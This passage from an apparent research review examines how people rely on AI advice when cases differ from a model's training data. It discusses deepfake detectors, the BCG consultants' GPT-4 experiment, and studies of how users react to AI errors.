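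Speech detectors can fail even more badly. *Warning*, a study of faked voices, measured the chance that a detector or a listener would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, which is 50% for guessing. Detectors scored 100% on the kind of speech they were trained on and about 25% on other speech, while people scored around 75%. The other speech was truly unlike the training data, but people and detectors worked separately, so the study does not show whether listeners would have trusted their own judgment over a detector's.

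### What counts as a shift for a language model

Anyone with the bail aid's training records can check whether they include a 19-year-old. But a language model is trained on a vast amount of text that its developer may not disclose, so researchers often can't check whether that text includes cases like the one they are studying.

Even a complete list of the training data would not always show whether a case is unlike it. Suppose a consultant asks a model why a small shoe company's sales are falling. The training data may include thousands of case studies with the same structure, even if it doesn't mention the company. Whether the question is out-of-distribution depends on whether one compares the facts, the type of problem or the reasoning required. Developers also train models further on examples and feedback that they may not publish, and a model with web access can look up facts that its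 training data lacked.

Users often can't see a boundary between the questions a model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the errors as local and opaque. A model may answer one question correctly and give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. A model that is very good on average can still be hard to use well, because its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

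Researchers therefore use substitutes for a known shift, and each has its own problem:

- *Tasks that the model fails.* These guarantee that people will meet bad advice, but the model may have failed on a perfectly familiar kind of task. The next model may also succeed.
- *Events after the training data ends.* The facts are new to the model unless it can search for them, but the type of problem may be old. A model that has read thousands of quarterly reports will find little that is strange in the latest one.
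- *Unusual formats.* As Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, point out, AI systems can fail on riddles after somebody rewords them. Rewording can keep the right answer the same, which makes the comparison clean, but later models may learn from published examples.
- *Difficult cases.* *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which physicians interview simulated patients with challenging conditions, with or without live suggestions from an AI. It measures how often physicians submit a diagnosis that matches a wrong suggestion. But a difficult patient may still resemble many in the training data.

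Researchers who need cases that truly differ from the training data can use a language model whose training data is published, or train one themselves and leave a category of cases out. Either way, the model will probably be weaker than the ones people use at work.

### Consultants with GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known experiment with language models at work used a task that the model failed. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023 and was first reported in a working paper that year. The authors call the uneven boundary between what an AI can and cannot do the "jagged frontier".

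About half the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Those with access to the model produced better work in less time. The other 373 had to recommend a strategy from a spreadsheet and interview notes. This task had a single correct answer, and the researchers had tested and revised it until GPT-4 could not solve it without human guidance. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

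| Strategy task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and advice on prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation (%) | 84 | 71 | 60 |
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants who used GPT-4 were therefore 13 points less accurate than those who worked without it, and those who also got the extra advice were 24 points less accurate. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not report GPT-4's own accuracy on this task. If it had always made the wrong recommendation, consultants who used it would still have been 60 to 71 points more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

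The advice on prompting consisted of videos and documents on using the tool effectively. It did not protect consultants from the error and may have made it more likely, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. This result, like that of the debugging exercise with hotel reviews, suggests that general training does not necessarily help people notice when an AI is wrong.

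Wrong recommendations also became more persuasive. Among consultants who gave the wrong answer, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence than those without it. A manager who read only the finished recommendation would have had less reason to doubt it. Experiments that end when a person selects an answer cannot detect this harm.

The experiment did not test whether consultants who had learned to trust GPT-4 on familiar tasks carried that trust over to an unfamiliar one, because different people did the shoe and strategy tasks. It also did not establish that the strategy task was unlike GPT-4's training data, and this was the only task studied on which the AI was wrong.

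In the published version, footwear experts graded the shoe work again and confirmed the benefits. These checks did not repeat the strategy task, so the finding that GPT-4 made people less accurate still rests on the original 373 consultants.

The result is little evidence of what current models can do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, concludes that leading models have surpassed documented expert performance on a broad range of well-specified tasks, although they remain uneven in areas such as long projects and judging their own confidence. A current model might solve the 2023 strategy case easily. The evidence that people followed a plausible but wrong analysis in their own field may still apply as models improve.

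Better models are also harder for people to improve on. If a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, people break even when they override its wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which they override its right ones. They will also see its errors less often, so they will have fewer chances to learn where the errors occur. If a shift lowered the model's accuracy to 80%, the break-even ratio would fall to 4, but only people who noticed the shift would know to check more carefully.

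### Learning from errors on easy and hard tasks

In a study of 577 US adults, Anthis and colleagues partly tested whether people can learn from a model's mistakes where they should stop relying on it. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to more complex ones. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five diagrams, either the easiest or the hardest. People then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

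Average bids fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones (23 versus 25 cents), although the researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more.

People may have reacted too weakly to the number of errors. The best bids for someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who did not mind risk, would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents between the groups with the fewest and the most errors. The actual bids dropped by 6 cents. But people had to write their own instructions for the tool in this phase, and doubts about their own skill could have lowered the bids and narrowed the gap.

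The researchers produced the errors themselves, so the diagrams were not shifted cases. The experiment also measured willingness to use the tool, not the accuracy of a team. Its main comparisons use each group's average bid, which does not show whether people who saw failures only on complex diagrams then bid less for complex ones. Bidding that way would be more like a judge trusting an aid for 40-year-olds but doubting it for teenagers.

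### Which laboratory findings hold up

The table compares the main laboratory findings with the evidence from professionals, videos and language models. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed here tested the finding in these settings.

| Laboratory finding | Evidence in these settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI loses its advantage over people on shifted cases | Detectors did far worse than people on home videos and unfamiliar speech | Confirmed on true shifts |
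| Wrong advice still misleads people on shifted cases | Groh and colleagues found this for two political deepfakes | Confirmed, on very few cases |
| Explanations do little to help people reject wrong advice | Heatmaps did not significantly help clinicians with a biased model | Confirmed for wrong advice, untested on shifted cases |
| Advice made no detectable difference to accuracy on shifted defendants | Advice cut accuracy by 15 to 22 points on the political deepfakes | Contradicted, but only where the advice was wrong |
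| People given static explanations were no better than random at choosing which predictions to override on familiar defendants | De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners overrode wrong labels more often than right ones | Contradicted for people with better information |
| People adjust too similarly on familiar and shifted cases, and warnings help | None | Untested |
| People override more on shifted cases, mostly where the AI is wrong | None with right and wrong advice on both kinds of case | Untested |

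Neither contradiction is conclusive. The bail experiment mixed right and wrong advice about young defendants, so harm from the wrong advice could have cancelled the benefit of the right advice. The child-welfare workers could see correct records that the tool had misread, while participants in the bail task saw only the attributes that the AI used.

The last two findings may be easiest to test with faked video. Researchers can make fakes with a method they kept out of a detector's training data, so they know which videos are unlike that data and which are fake. They could ask professionals who check videos, such as journalists or forensic examiners, to judge real and fake videos, both like and unlike the training data, and show the detector's estimate to only half of the participants. Warning some participants when a video is unlike the training data would show whether professionals can use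 that information without also rejecting good advice.
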